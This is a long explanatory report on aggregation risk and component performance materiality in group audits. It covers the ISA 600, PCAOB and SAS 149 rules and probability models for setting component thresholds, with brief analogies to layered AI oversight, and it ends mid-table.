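# Component materiality and aggregation risk in group audits, with the parallel in recursive AI oversight

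## How a group audit is divided and what the standards require

A group audit is the audit of a single set of accounts that combines the figures of several businesses, most often a parent company and its subsidiaries. The auditor who signs the opinion on the combined accounts rarely tests every figure in person. Other auditors, often in other countries, each test the figures of one subsidiary and report what they find. The signing auditor sets the threshold each of them works to, and the lower the threshold, the smaller the errors their work can be expected to catch. An error too small to matter in one subsidiary may matter when added to similar errors in others. Auditors call the probability of this happening "aggregation risk". To address it, auditing standards require the threshold for each part of the group to be lower than the threshold for the combined accounts.

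The same problem arises outside accounting whenever a verdict on a large piece of work rests on separate verdicts on its parts, each with some room for error. Researchers have proposed supervising AI systems this way, with some models judging pieces of another model's work and passing their verdicts upward. These researchers also have to decide how much error to tolerate in the verdicts on individual pieces.

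### Misstatement, materiality and detection risk

A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require. It can be an error, as when a clerk books a January sale in December by mistake, or fraud, as when a manager invents a sale. An audit gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, but auditors do not undertake to find every misstatement. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.

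In the United States, the legal definition of materiality comes from a 1976 Supreme Court ruling. The Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US, starts from that definition. But auditors need an amount to plan work such as a stock count, so the PCAOB's *AS 2105* also requires them to express materiality as a specified amount of money, chosen in light of the company's earnings and other factors.

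Materiality thresholds deal with size, but an item can also be material because of its nature. A small payment to a director's private company may matter to investors because of who received it. The PCAOB requires a separate, lower materiality level for a particular account where smaller errors would sway a reasonable investor. It concedes that auditors cannot ordinarily design tests for misstatements that are material only for qualitative reasons.

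Suppose an auditor has set materiality at $5 million for the combined accounts of a group with five subsidiaries of equal size. The auditor would regard the accounts as materially misstated if the group's reported profit were $6 million too high, but ordinarily not if it were $2 million too high.

The auditor plans tests around an amount lower than the full $5 million, called performance materiality, because tests miss some errors and managers sometimes decline to correct the errors that tests find. In the example, group performance materiality is $3.75 million, or 75% of $5 million (the percentage is only an illustration). The remaining $1.25 million is room for errors that no one finds or corrects. A lower threshold makes the audit more expensive because the auditor has to test larger samples and look more closely at smaller items.

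Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss a misstatement. It never falls to zero, because auditors examine samples and sometimes apply good procedures badly. The overall risk of an audit is that the auditor signs a clean opinion on accounts that are materially wrong. This risk depends on how likely the accounts are to contain material misstatements and how likely the audit is to miss them.

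### Who does the work and who answers for it

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that national bodies adopt or adapt. Group audits fall under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), usually called ISA 600, which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2023. The version issued by Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, repeats the guidance on aggregation risk almost word for word.

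The group auditor, meaning the partner responsible for the opinion and the staff who work directly with that partner, first decides what the components are. A component is a unit that the group auditor treats as one for audit work, and it need not be a legal company. Three subsidiaries in the same place, with similar businesses and the same managers and accounting system, may form a single component. A service centre that processes invoices for the whole group may also be a component. Component auditors then do some or all of the work. They may come from another office of the group auditor's firm, an affiliated firm or an unrelated one.

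The IAASB holds the group partner accountable for the whole audit and counts component auditors as members of the group auditor's team. The audit report may not mention a component auditor unless law or regulation requires it. An error in a subsidiary goes undetected only if the component auditor and then the group auditor both miss it, and the IAASB includes both failures in detection risk. The group auditor therefore has to take part in the component auditors' work and may not simply collect their conclusions.

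### The rule in ISA 600

In paragraph 14 of the standard, the IAASB defines aggregation risk as the probability that uncorrected and undetected misstatements together exceed materiality for the accounts as a whole. Uncorrected misstatements are those an auditor has found but management has not corrected, so the group auditor can add them up. The definition uses a probability because the amount of undetected misstatement is unknown.

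Suppose that each of the five subsidiaries overstates its profit by $1.2 million and no auditor notices. The group's profit is then $6 million too high, and the accounts are materially wrong even though no subsidiary's error comes near $5 million. If three subsidiaries instead overstate by $1.2 million and two understate by the same amount, the errors mostly cancel, and the group figure is off by $1.2 million. The standard contains no calculation of how likely undetected errors are to add up or cancel.

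Aggregation risk exists in a single company too, where the audit team tests sales, stock and debts separately. The IAASB considers it more important in groups because the same kind of figure is more likely to be spread over several units and tested in pieces. It adds that the risk generally increases with the number of components at which auditors work separately. The accounting firm RSM US objected to that last statement in a comment letter, *Proposed Statement on Auditing Standards, Special Considerations* (2022), when American standard-setters proposed to copy it. The firm argued that many factors drive the risk, including how far the figures are spread out and how frequent and large the errors are, and suggested deleting the sentence. The objection has some force, since fifty well-run branches with hardly any errors may carry less aggregation risk than three subsidiaries with poor bookkeeping.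 Still, the IAASB's sentence is qualified by "generally", and if the threshold and the quality of the bookkeeping stay the same, more components mean more places for an undetected error.

Paragraph 35(a) applies only when figures in the group accounts are split across components for the audit. The group auditor must then determine component performance materiality, the planning threshold for work at one component, and set it lower than group performance materiality. In the example, each subsidiary's threshold must be below $3.75 million. If all five subsidiaries record their sales in one central system and the auditor tests those sales as a single population, there is nothing to aggregate across components, and the auditor will often use the full $3.75 million.

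Under paragraph 35(b), the group auditor sets a separate threshold above which component auditors must report the misstatements they find. This threshold may not exceed what is clearly trivial for the group. Suppose it is $250,000. A component auditor whose testing is based on a component performance materiality of $1 million must still report a $400,000 error in the stock figures. Five such errors, one in each subsidiary, would give the group auditor a known total of $2 million.

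Component auditors must report such errors even when the subsidiary has already corrected them. The IAASB added corrected misstatements to the list in paragraph 45(e) during the 2022 revision. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2022), written by the board's staff, explains that a corrected error in one component may point to similar errors in others. An unexpectedly large number of errors, corrected or not, may also mean that more remain undetected, and the group auditor may then order further work at some components. At the end of the audit, under paragraph 52, the group partner evaluates how all the uncorrected misstatements affect the opinion.

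Known errors therefore reach the group auditor, who must evaluate them. For undetected errors, the group auditor depends on the thresholds having been set low enough when the work began.

### How little the rule fixes

The table compares several threshold amounts for each subsidiary in the example. The third column shows the aggregate multiple, which is the sum of the five thresholds divided by group materiality of $5 million. The last two columns compare each amount with the ceiling in ISA 600 and the higher ceiling that the PCAOB applies.

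| Threshold for each of five subsidiaries | Sum of the five | Sum divided by group materiality | Below ISA 600 ceiling ($3.75 million) | Below PCAOB ceiling ($5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.75 million | $3.75 million | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| $1 million | $5 million | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| $2 million | $10 million | 2.0 | yes | yes |
| $3.7 million | $18.5 million | 3.7 | yes | yes |
| $4.9 million | $24.5 million | 4.9 | no | yes |

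A group auditor could give each of the five subsidiaries a threshold of $3.7 million and satisfy the literal text of paragraph 35(a). The thresholds would add up to $18.5 million, in an audit meant to give assurance about $5 million. That sum would not break any rule. In paragraph A116 of the standard's guidance, the IAASB explains that a component's amount need not be an arithmetical share of group performance materiality and that the component amounts may together exceed it.

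If the sum of the component thresholds could not exceed group performance materiality of $3.75 million, each of the five subsidiaries would have a threshold of $750,000. The group would then pay for an audit that guards against all five being wrong by nearly the maximum, in the same direction, in the same year, which is unlikely unless the errors have a common cause. Some excess over group performance materiality is therefore reasonable, but paragraph A116 doesn't limit how large it can be.

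Other parts of the standard weigh against $3.7 million. Paragraph 14(e) defines component performance materiality as an amount set to reduce aggregation risk to "an appropriately low level". Paragraph A118 lists factors the group auditor may consider, the first of which is how far the figures are spread across components. The threshold should ordinarily be lower when the spread is wider. An amount close to group performance materiality suits a group in which one component makes up most of the accounts, but this group is divided equally among five subsidiaries. The group auditor must also document the basis for the amount, and $3.7 million would be hard to justify convincingly.

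The same provisions give auditors much less guidance on choosing between $1 million and $2 million. The board does not quantify "appropriately low", so two competent auditors could choose those two amounts for the same group and each cite the same paragraphs in support.

The thresholds also do not have to be equal. A group auditor may set a lower one for a subsidiary with unusual transactions or one where earlier audits found many errors. The IAASB also allows the group auditor to take the group's ownership share into account. If the group owns 30% of a company and records 30% of its profit, a $1 million error in that company's profit changes the group's profit by only $300,000. Component auditors may know better than the group auditor where errors are likely, so the board suggests that the group auditor may consult them on the threshold and may tell them what group performance materiality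 is. The group auditor then tells the component auditors the threshold. If they find more or larger errors than expected, the group auditor needs to reconsider the expectations used to set it.

Groups with many small units are harder to fit into this scheme. A retailer may have 400 shops, none of them material alone, that together bring in most of the group's revenue. Component performance materiality applies only where auditors do work on a component's own figures, and no one will audit 400 shops separately. The IAASB says the auditor may either test the shops' sales centrally, where the shops share systems and controls, or test a selection of shops, preferably chosen somewhat unpredictably so that a fraudster cannot prepare. Errors in shops that nobody visits still count toward the total that must stay below $5 million.

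### The American standards

Auditors of companies listed in the US follow the PCAOB's standards, which use the term "tolerable misstatement" for the planning threshold. Under paragraph .10 of AS 2105, which covers companies with several locations or business units, the auditor should set tolerable misstatement for each location low enough that uncorrected and undetected misstatements are appropriately unlikely to add up to a material misstatement of the consolidated accounts. The amount for each location should therefore be less than materiality for the accounts as a whole. The same wording appears in the PCAOB's *Consideration of Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010).

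In the example, the PCAOB's ceiling is $5 million and the ceiling in ISA 600 is $3.75 million, so a threshold of $4.9 million for every subsidiary would pass the PCAOB's numerical test and fail the IAASB's. The difference matters less than it may seem to, because both boards also require the probability of a material total misstatement to be appropriately low, and that requirement would normally rule out any amount above either ceiling. With five equal subsidiaries, an auditor who could not justify $4.9 million under the probability requirement would find $3.7 million almost as hard to justify.

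Most audits of private companies in the US fall under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The Journal of Accountancy's *SAS 149 is coming* explains that the institute's new standard on group audits, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 149, applies to group accounts for periods ending on or after 15 December 2026. For private groups with a calendar year, it will therefore first apply to the audit of their 2026 accounts. Auditors will direct their work to wherever they judge the risk of material misstatement to be, rather than begin by identifying "significant components". One reason for the change, according to an earlier Journal of Accountancy report on the proposal, was that auditors applied component materiality differently, particularly in relation to aggregation risk.

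SAS 149 sets the same ceiling as the international standard. In the draft that RSM reviewed, component performance materiality "should be lower than group performance materiality", which again means less than $3.75 million for each of the five subsidiaries. The draft also bars a reporting threshold above what is clearly trivial to the group. According to an older Journal of Accountancy article, the outgoing American rule already required component materiality to be below group materiality and component performance materiality to be below group performance materiality.

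The Journal of Accountancy article on SAS 149 illustrates aggregation risk with a group whose regional units each misstate revenue by less than their own thresholds, but whose combined misstatement exceeds group materiality. The example fits undetected errors best, because component auditors must report every misstatement they find that is more than clearly trivial, and the group auditor can then add those up.

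Unlike ISA 600, the American standard SAS 149 lets the group partner share responsibility by naming, in the audit report, another auditor who has audited a component. The Journal of Accountancy article uses the new term "referred-to auditor" for this person, who is not part of the group auditor's team. Under the outgoing rule, the group auditor did not have to determine materiality for a component audited in this way, because the other auditor took responsibility for it. Any errors that auditor misses still enter the consolidated accounts. The IAASB's 2003 draft also allowed divided responsibility where national rules permitted it. The board dropped the idea in 2005 with the support of most respondents, though a few still defended it as useful for large investments that the group does not control.

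### Why the IAASB left the amount open

The ceiling in ISA 600 came out of a dispute over how many thresholds a group audit needs, recorded in the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2007), the staff paper on an earlier version of the standard. A March 2006 draft had required three levels of materiality: one for the group, a lower one for each component (then called component materiality), and a still lower one that auditors would use to assess risks and design tests within the component. In an invented example, these might be $5 million for the group, $2 million for a subsidiary and $1.5 million for the testing within it.

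Some commenters on the draft did not understand the levels, and others disagreed with them. The board was also divided. Members who wanted all three levels began by arguing that if component materiality equalled group materiality, the audit would fall short of its planned level of assurance even if no one found any misstatements.

Clean results can still leave undetected errors that add up. In the example, tests built around $5 million have a good chance of catching a $5 million error in a subsidiary but a much poorer chance of catching one of $1.5 million. Five clean reports therefore make it unlikely that any one subsidiary is wrong by $5 million, but they do far less to exclude five errors of $1.5 million each, which together come to $7.5 million. This gap in assurance was already in the audit plan, and no number of clean reports from tests of that kind would close it.

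The same members applied this reasoning within each subsidiary. Errors inside a subsidiary can also add up to more than its threshold, so the component auditor needs a working amount below it. The members also saw a practical benefit in this margin, because a component auditor who finds a modest error does not have to redesign the tests, and the group auditor does not have to reopen the work at the other four subsidiaries.

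Their opponents on the board thought the third level would create unnecessary work, especially at subsidiaries not legally required to have their own audit. Some members added that auditors often merged the second and third levels in practice. Others objected to making the group auditor responsible for the lowest amount, which they considered too detailed a requirement for a principles-based standard.

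The majority agreed on a compromise under which the group auditor had to set the first two levels. Either the component auditor or the group auditor would set the third, and the group auditor would evaluate whether it was appropriate. The IAASB also acknowledged that a group auditor might set component materiality at the lower, working level from the start and use the same figure for both purposes. The board approved the standard unanimously in July 2007.

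In 2022 the board went further and dropped the term component materiality. Some respondents wanted to keep it for cases in which the group auditor asks for a full audit of a component. The IAASB declined, because local law also requires many subsidiaries to have their own accounts audited, with a separate materiality based on those accounts. Auditors set that figure to protect people who rely on the subsidiary's accounts, such as a local bank that has lent to it. They set component performance materiality to support the opinion on the group, and the board wanted a name that distinguished the two. The change also lowered the ceiling. In the example, component materiality had only to be under the group materiality of $5 million, whereas component performance materiality has to be under $3.75 million.

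Respondents wanted more guidance to help group auditors determine the amount appropriately and consistently, and some asked for examples. The IAASB added the paragraph about components that make up a large part of the group, and a statement that setting the amount "is not a simple mechanical calculation" and involves professional judgment. It concluded that any worked examples belonged in separate support materials. Although some methods may be more common in practice than others, printing examples in the standard might lead readers to think that the board had endorsed one approach.

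The worry is understandable, because auditors may copy an example in a standard and inspectors may come to expect it, and a method that suits five equal subsidiaries may suit a bank with one dominant unit badly. Without an example, however, inspectors and investors have no figure in the text against which to check a threshold of $2 million. *Group Audits, Group-Level Controls, and Component Materiality* (Stewart and Kinney, 2013) had already noted that the earlier standards required appropriate component amounts but did not explain how to determine them, which left auditors using a variety of methods. The available methods include tables of multiples that rise with the number of components and formulas that divide materiality by square roots. ISA 600 allows an auditor to use any of them as long as the result stays below the ceiling and the file contains a basis for it.

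## The probability that small undetected errors add up

Choosing between a $1 million and a $2 million threshold depends on an assumption about how errors in different subsidiaries combine. The formulas and worked figures below are original to this report, except where a source is cited, and require only elementary probability.

### Five audits with a 5% risk each

The Journal of Accountancy's *Component Materiality for Group Audits* (2008) uses the same example group. Suppose each subsidiary's threshold is close to the full $5 million, and each component audit has a 5% risk of missing an error above that threshold. If the five audits are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the probability that at least one misses such an error is about 23%. The article equates this figure with the risk of an undetected material misstatement in the group accounts,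 and concludes that the thresholds are far too high.

The conclusion is right, but 23% is the wrong number for it. The formula, 1 − 0.95⁵, includes neither the threshold nor group materiality. If every threshold were cut to $1 million, the result would still be 23%, as long as each audit kept a 5% risk of missing an error above its threshold. Yet a single undetected error of $1.2 million would not make the group accounts materially wrong. With thresholds of $5 million, five undetected overstatements of $1.2 million each would make the group accounts materially wrong, even though no audit had missed an error above its threshold. The article's companion note in the Journal of Accountancy acknowledges that the model does not explicitly consider small errors that add up, or errors that are systematic rather than independent.

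The 23% is also misleading when audits tend to fail together. The probability of at least one failure would fall to 5% if all five always failed at once, even though five simultaneous failures are usually much worse for the group accounts than one. It would rise to 25% if no two ever failed in the same year. The calculation ignores the size and direction of the errors that the failed audits missed.

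The 5% is a convention. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, remarked that the 5% in the appendix to an American standard was apparently meant as an illustration but "seems to have become a standard". Leslie also argued that auditors should care about how likely the accounts are to be wrong once the audit has found nothing. In one of Leslie's examples, a material error is present with probability 75%, and the company's controls, the auditor's analytical review and the detailed tests miss it with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 25%. The probability that an error exists and all three miss it is therefore 2.25%. But among audits that find nothing, 8.26% involve accounts with a material error. For five such subsidiaries, the formula behind the 23% gives 11% using the first figure and 35% using the second.

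### What the formulas assume

Let M be group materiality, n the number of subsidiaries and T the threshold for each. The group auditor wants at most a 5% probability that the undetected errors add up to more than M in either direction. Each component audit leaves a 5% probability of an undetected error larger than T in its subsidiary. The subsidiaries are equal in size, auditors examine all of them, and management has corrected every error the auditors found. None of the results hold unless component auditors respond to a lower T with larger samples and closer checks that shrink the remaining errors.

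The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), published with federal inspectors general for audits of government agencies, divides an audit's exposure into uncorrected misstatements, untested amounts and audit precision (roughly, the room for error that remains in the amounts auditors did test). The formulas cover only audit precision. A group auditor can allow for the other two by starting from group performance materiality of $3.75 million instead of $5 million. The thresholds from the formulas then fall by a quarter, or by more if the subsidiaries share a tendency to overstate profit.

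### Errors that all point the same way

Suppose every subsidiary overstates its profit by exactly T. The total is nT, and it stays within M only if

T = M/n.

In the example, this gives $1 million, an aggregate multiple of 1. The calculation assumes that no error exceeds T and otherwise uses no probability.

CPA Practice Advisor's *Group Audits* illustrates aggregation risk with five subsidiaries that each have a small inventory error, below a threshold of $80,000. The errors total $100,000. If they are equal, each is $20,000, and they add up to $100,000 only because all five are overstatements or all five are understatements. If each error were equally likely to be either, independently of the others, all five would be in the same direction in 2 of 32 combinations, or about 6% of the time.

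The same count applies to the example's five errors of $1.2 million. In 2 of the 32 combinations, all five errors point the same way, and the group's profit is misstated by $6 million. In 10, four errors point one way and one the other, so the net error is $3.6 million. In the remaining 20, the split is three to two, and the net error is $1.2 million.

### Independent errors

Real errors vary in size as well as direction. Suppose each subsidiary's undetected error follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, with the same standard deviation σ, a measure of spread. Such an error is more than 1.96σ from zero 5% of the time, so the component audits give T = 1.96σ.

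If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. The total has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n. For the total to exceed M only 5% of the time, M must equal 1.96σ√n, which is T√n. Therefore

T = M/√n.

With five subsidiaries, T is $5 million divided by 2.236, or $2.24 million. The five thresholds sum to $11.2 million, an aggregate multiple of 2.24. The 1.96 cancels out, so T would be the same at a risk of 1% or 10%, provided the auditor accepts the same risk for each subsidiary and for the group. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk at each subsidiary but only 2% for the group, as in the binomial model behind the Journal of Accountancy's benchmark multiples, would have to lower T to $1.88 million.

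The rule extends to unequal thresholds, whose squares must add up to M². For example, one subsidiary could have a threshold of $3 million and the other four $2 million each, since 9 + 4 × 4 = 25.

The square-root rule is a textbook result about sums of independent quantities. Auditors face the same problem when they draw several samples and need one margin of error for all of them. The 2001 edition of GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* lists "computing the combined precision for all sampling applications" among the matters for consultation. The 2026 edition still gives the general advice to consult a sampling specialist when a procedure involves complex statistics.

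The assumption that errors are normally distributed is a weak point. According to the National Academies Press survey *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, Johnson, Leitch and Neter (1981) examined 55 sets of accounts receivable (money customers owe) and found a median error rate of 2.4% of items, so a typical sample of 100 items would contain about two errors. For 26 sets of inventory records, the median was 15.4%. The errors included outliers and did not follow a bell curve. The firm supplying the data had chosen sets with unusually many errors, so most accounts probably contain fewer.

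The square-root rule can fail when errors are rare and large, even if they are independent. Suppose each subsidiary has no undetected error in 95 years out of 100 and an undetected overstatement of $6 million in the other five. Every component audit then meets its 5% target with a threshold of $2.24 million, but a single error pushes the group past $5 million. The group's risk is 23%, as in the Journal of Accountancy's calculation. Lowering the threshold to $1 million would reduce that risk only if the extra testing caught some of those errors.

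### Correlated errors

Correlation measures how far two quantities move together. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for normal errors that always match. Suppose every pair of subsidiaries has the same correlation r. The variance of the total then includes, besides the n separate variances, a contribution of rσ² for each subsidiary paired with each of the others. There are n(n − 1) such contributions, so the variance is nσ²(1 + (n − 1)r). The steps that gave the square-root rule now give

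T = M/√(n(1 + (n − 1)r)).

With five subsidiaries and r = 0.3, the expression under the root is 5 × 2.2 = 11, and T falls to $1.51 million. The formula reduces to M/√n at r = 0 and to M/n at r = 1.

The next table uses the same model to give the probability that the group total exceeds $5 million at thresholds an auditor might choose.

| Threshold for each of five subsidiaries | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 1 |
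|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.001% | 0.3% | 5% |
| $2 million | 3% | 14% | 33% |
| $3.7 million | 24% | 42% | 60% |
| $5 million | 38% | 55% | 70% |

With a threshold of $2 million, the group's risk meets a 5% target if errors are independent but far exceeds it if their correlation is 0.3. The numerical ceiling in ISA 600 allows a threshold of $3.7 million, which leaves a 24% risk even under the most favourable assumption in the table. The Journal of Accountancy article describes $1 million as over-auditing because the group's risk would be extremely low. That risk is about one in 85,000 if errors are independent, but $1 million only just meets the target if they are perfectly correlated.

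The value of 0.3 is illustrative. ISA 600 does not require the group auditor to estimate a correlation, and one year's audit of five subsidiaries would provide very little data for estimating one.

The assumption matters more as the number of components grows. The aggregate multiple is nT/M, which under the formula equals √(n/(1 + (n − 1)r)). The denominator equals nr + (1 − r), which is never less than nr. So for any positive r, the fraction is at most 1/r and the aggregate multiple is at most 1/√r, however many components the group has.

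| Number of components | Multiple with independent errors | Multiple at r = 0.1 | Multiple at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.89 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 2.63 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 3.03 | 1.80 |
| Upper limit | none | 3.16 | 1.83 |

There is a limit because each subsidiary's error has a part common to the whole group as well as a part of its own. The correlation r is the share of the variance that comes from the common part. As the number of subsidiaries grows, their individual parts increasingly offset one another, but the common part cannot cancel out because it has the same sign in every subsidiary. The same limit would apply to any set of checkers that share some of their errors, including AI models.

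Suppose the group in the example consisted of 100 equal units instead of five. The square-root rule would allow each a threshold of $500,000. A correlation of 0.3 would lower that to about $90,000, not far above the arithmetic rule's $50,000. Much weaker correlations also matter with this many units. If an auditor assumes independence and sets the threshold at $500,000, but the true correlation is 0.01, the probability that the total exceeds $5 million is 16% rather than 5%.

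### A shared bias

The formulas so far are for errors centred on zero, with overstatements and understatements equally likely. If each subsidiary instead overstates its profit by an average of b, with independent variation around that average, the expected total overstatement across n subsidiaries is nb. The spread around that total grows only in proportion to √n.

Counting only overstatements, and keeping the 5% risk at both levels, the threshold becomes

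T = b + (M − nb)/√n.

A bias of $500,000 in each of the five subsidiaries uses up $2.5 million of the $5 million and lowers T from $2.24 million to $1.62 million. A bias of $1 million leaves no room for independent variation, so the target can be met only if every subsidiary overstates by exactly $1 million. At any larger bias, the group accounts are more likely than not to be materially wrong, however small the random errors are.

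Unlike correlation, a fixed bias adds nothing to the variance, so an auditor who looked only at how widely the subsidiaries' errors varied would miss it. But auditors rarely know in advance whether there is a bias or how large it is. To them, it is an unknown amount common to all subsidiaries, which is what the correlation formula describes.

With many units, a bias can also be small enough to escape the reporting rules. If each of 100 branches overstates its profit by $60,000, the group's profit is overstated by $6 million. With a reporting threshold of $250,000, a component auditor who noticed the $60,000 error would not have to report it. However, paragraph 45 of ISA 600 requires component auditors to report signs of possible management bias and any weaknesses in internal control that their work reveals, with no minimum amount for either. If the branches' software calculates discounts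 wrongly, a report of that flaw is more useful to the group auditor than a report of the $60,000 error.

### Why subsidiaries make the same errors

Shared systems are the most obvious reason small errors add up. If all five subsidiaries use accounting software that records sales a day too early, all five overstate sales at the year end. A shared service centre that misreads a type of invoice spreads the error to every subsidiary it serves. In paragraph 30, the IAASB requires the group auditor to understand how far the group integrates its information technology, centralises its accounting and uses common controls, and how consistent its accounting policies are. Consistency usually helps, but a group-wide policy that assumes too few customers will default overstates every subsidiary's profit.

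Targets can have the same effect without any instruction from above. Five managers whose bonuses depend on profit each have a reason to choose the more optimistic of two defensible estimates. Paragraph 30 includes the measures that people inside and outside the group use to judge each unit's performance, which are a good place to look for this pressure.

Fraud directed from the top is the worst case, because whoever directs it can choose how correlated the subsidiaries' misstatements are. An executive who knows or guesses the thresholds could have each subsidiary overstate its profit by slightly less than its threshold. Under the square-root rule, the total could then approach $11.2 million. The aggregate multiple therefore also measures how large the total error could be, relative to group materiality, with every subsidiary just inside its threshold. Auditors should reconsider component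 materiality if they see a heightened risk of fraud, according to the 2008 article's companion note in the Journal of Accountancy.

The same note lists effective entity-level controls and communication between audit teams as protection against systematic errors. Communication helps because a component auditor who finds the flaw in one subsidiary can warn the other four teams. The effect of controls is harder to assess, because a good group-wide control makes errors smaller and rarer in every subsidiary, but when it fails, it fails in all of them at once. The total risk may therefore be smaller but the remaining errors more correlated, so an auditor should not treat the control as a reason to assume independence.

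The Journal of Accountancy's *Qualitative considerations for allocating materiality to components in a group audit* (2014) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It associates higher aggregation risk, and so lower component thresholds, with less homogeneous groups, which have separate systems, diverse products and few group-wide controls. But errors in such subsidiaries should be more nearly independent, which would allow higher thresholds under the correlation formula.

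The two views are compatible once we consider how auditors test. If the subsidiaries share a system and face similar risks, the auditor may, according to the article, test their receivables as a single population, so there are no separate results to add up. Separate systems usually require separate tests and may also contain more errors. The danger arises when subsidiaries share a system but auditors test each one separately and set thresholds as if errors were independent.

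### When errors cancel

Errors cancel most reliably when they have separate causes and no one benefits from pushing them in one direction. According to the National Academies Press survey, a 1982 study by Hylas and Ashton of one large firm's audits identified unintentional human error as the most likely cause of recording errors. When clerks in two subsidiaries each miscount stock, their mistakes are unrelated.

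Some errors cancel exactly. If one subsidiary books a $1 million repair bill that belongs to another, its profit is $1 million too low and the other's is $1 million too high. Apart from tax and the shares of outside investors, group profit is unaffected. Both errors would still matter in the subsidiaries' own accounts.

The direction of errors varied by type of account. Johnson and colleagues found that inventory errors went both ways about equally often, whereas errors in receivables were mostly overstatements. Ham, Losell and Smieliauskas (1985), using data from another accounting firm, found that errors in accounts payable (money owed to suppliers) and purchases tended to be understatements. Errors in opposite directions can still have the same effect on profit. Booking a sale too early overstates receivables, leaving a supplier's invoice out of the books understates payables, and both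 raise profit. Other errors don't affect profit. For example, if a clerk forgets to record a customer's payment, receivables are too high and cash is too low, but profit is unchanged.

These studies looked at individual accounts, so they don't measure the correlation between subsidiaries. They do suggest that errors in receivables and payables probably don't average zero. The original form of monetary-unit sampling, a common method in which every dollar in an account has the same chance of selection, assumes that all errors are overstatements. On that assumption, no error offsets another, and an auditor has to subtract the total expected overstatement in all five subsidiaries from the $5 million before using the square-root rule.

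## Benchmark multiples and square-root allocation

The threshold formulas require an estimate of how strongly errors in different subsidiaries are correlated, which group auditors rarely have. Steven Glover, Douglas Prawitt, Jonathan Liljegren and William Messier published a simpler method in the 2008 Journal of Accountancy article that also contains the 23% calculation. Their method counts failed audits and leaves out the sizes of errors. It produces a "benchmark multiple", an upper bound on the aggregate multiple, which they offered as a reference point for the group partner's judgment.

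### From failed audits to a multiple

In the model, a component audit fails if it misses a misstatement above that component's threshold. Each of the five subsidiaries' audits independently has a 5% risk of failing, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in five tosses of a biased coin.

| Failed audits out of five | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 77.4% |
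| One | 20.4% |
| Two | 2.1% |
| Three or more | 0.12% |

The group auditor also picks an acceptable risk for the whole group, which Glover and colleagues put at 2%. The auditor then finds the smallest number of audit failures that has at most a 2% chance of being exceeded. The chance of more than one failure is 2.26% and the chance of more than two is 0.12%, so the answer is two. Excel's CRITBINOM function can calculate this number.

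The auditor then divides the five components by the two tolerable failures, which gives a multiple of 2.5. Multiplying group materiality of $5 million by 2.5 gives the auditor $12.5 million to allocate, or $2.5 million for each of five equal subsidiaries.

The division makes sense if each failed audit misses an error exactly equal to its threshold T and the other audits miss nothing. Two failures then leave a total error of 2T, which stays within M if T is M/2. If the model allows for k failures, T is M/k, and the n thresholds add up to n/k times group materiality.

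Under the approach in the Journal of Accountancy article, the group auditor ends the audit by adding up the misstatements from all components, both found and projected from samples. The auditor then compares the total with $5 million, even though $12.5 million was allocated across the components.

### The published table

The article came with a table of multiples, so auditors do not have to run the model. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) still teaches the table. *Planning and Materiality in Group Audits Demystified* (2026), the slides for an ICAEW webinar, gives the multiples for groups of up to 50 components. The last column below adds √n, the multiple that would hold the group's risk at 5% if errors were normal and independent.

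| Number of components | Benchmark multiple | √n over the same range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| 3–4 | 2.0 | 1.73–2.00 |
| 5–6 | 2.5 | 2.24–2.45 |
| 7–9 | 3.0 | 2.65–3.00 |
| 10–14 | 3.5 | 3.16–3.74 |
| 15–19 | 4.0 | 3.87–4.36 |
| 20–25 | 4.5 | 4.47–5.00 |
| 26–30 | 5.0 | 5.10–5.48 |
| 31–40 | 5.5 | 5.57–6.32 |
| 41–50 | 6.0 | 6.40–7.07 |

The two columns are close, even though one comes from counting failures and the other from adding variances. The benchmark multiple is equal to or slightly above √n for up to nine components, and below √n from 21 components on. For a group of 50 equal units with materiality of $5 million, the table allocates $600,000 to each unit and the square-root rule allocates about $707,000.

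For five subsidiaries, the multiple's small excess over √n matters. If errors are normal and independent, thresholds of $2.5 million leave about an 8% chance that the total group error exceeds $5 million in either direction, roughly four times the 2% used in the model. The chance is about 7% if the auditor counts only overstatements at both levels. With 50 units and a multiple of 6, the two-sided calculation gives 2%.

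So the table looks more cautious as groups grow only if errors are independent. With a correlation of just 0.1 between every pair of units, the risk is about 14% for five subsidiaries and 34% for fifty. At ten components, the table's multiple rises above 3.16, the upper limit for that correlation.

### Small changes, large jumps

Five components have two tolerable failures only because the chance of more than one failure exceeds the 2% limit by about a quarter of a percentage point. If each component audit has a 4% risk of failing instead of 5%, that chance drops to 1.5%. The number of tolerable failures then falls to one, and dividing five by one gives a multiple of 5. Each subsidiary's threshold doubles from $2.5 million to $5 million, the allocation that Glover and colleagues rejected as unacceptably risky.

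Higher thresholds for better component audits are reasonable. But doubling the thresholds when the component risk falls below about 4.7% is unreasonable, because no auditor can estimate the risk of a failed audit that precisely.

Changing the number of components produces similar jumps. At a 5% component risk, the model allows one failure in groups of up to four components, two in groups of five to twelve, and three in groups of 13 to 21. Since the threshold is M/k, each of four subsidiaries could have a threshold of the full $5 million. If the group bought a fifth, the threshold for all five would drop to $2.5 million, and it would stay there for the next seven purchases.

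The next table gives the model's unrounded output at a group risk of 2%, next to the published multiples.

| Number of components | Published multiple | Model at 4% component risk | Model at 5% | Model at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
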